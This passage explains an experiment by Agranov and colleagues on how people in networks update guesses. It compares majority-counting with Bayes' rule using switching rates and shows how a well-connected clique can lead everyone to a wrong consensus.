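People tend to keep their last guess, so it is hard to infer a rule from the share of guesses that match it. Agranov and colleagues looked at 2,312 cases in which the majority form predicts that a member of a clique with no outside links will adopt the clique's first majority guess and keep it permanently. People did so in 81 percent of cases, but this is weaker support than it seems, because the figure was 96 percent for those who already held the majority view and 50 percent for those who had to change.

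The same habit can decide which of two rules appears to win. In the third round, Agranov and colleagues found 462 decisions by people who had so far followed both rules and for whom both gave a clear answer:

| Majority form requires | Bayes' rule requires | Share who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Staying | Staying | 1.8% |
| Switching | Staying | 5.1% |
| Staying | Switching | 32.8% |
| Switching | Switching | 42.1% |

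Bayes' rule matches 95 percent of decisions in the second row, and the majority form matches 67 percent in the third. An experimenter who collected only one of these two kinds of case would conclude that the rule under which people should do nothing was clearly better.

Comparing the other rows with the first gives a fairer test. A reason to switch that only a Bayesian would recognise raised the switching rate by 31 percentage points, while a local majority on its own raised it by 3. On these networks, people seem to have responded more to a better-informed neighbour than to the number of neighbours who disagreed with them. In the 40-person networks, however, participants nearly always sided with the majority against such a neighbour. This may be because a central person linked to everybody is easy to spot on a map of 18 people, whereas a neighbour who sees slightly more than the participant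 does is hard to spot among 40.

Group outcomes are harder still to interpret, because a group of Bayesians can fail in the same way as a group that counts guesses. Suppose nine people are all linked to one another, and each is also linked to a different outsider. Six of the nine draw an *a*, and the other twelve people in the network draw a *b*. Each member of the clique sees six guesses of A and four of B, counting her own, so all nine guess A in the second round. The outsiders then copy their neighbours in the clique, who they know have seen more guesses. Everyone ends up guessing A without any mistake in reasoning, although two-thirds of the balls were *b*.
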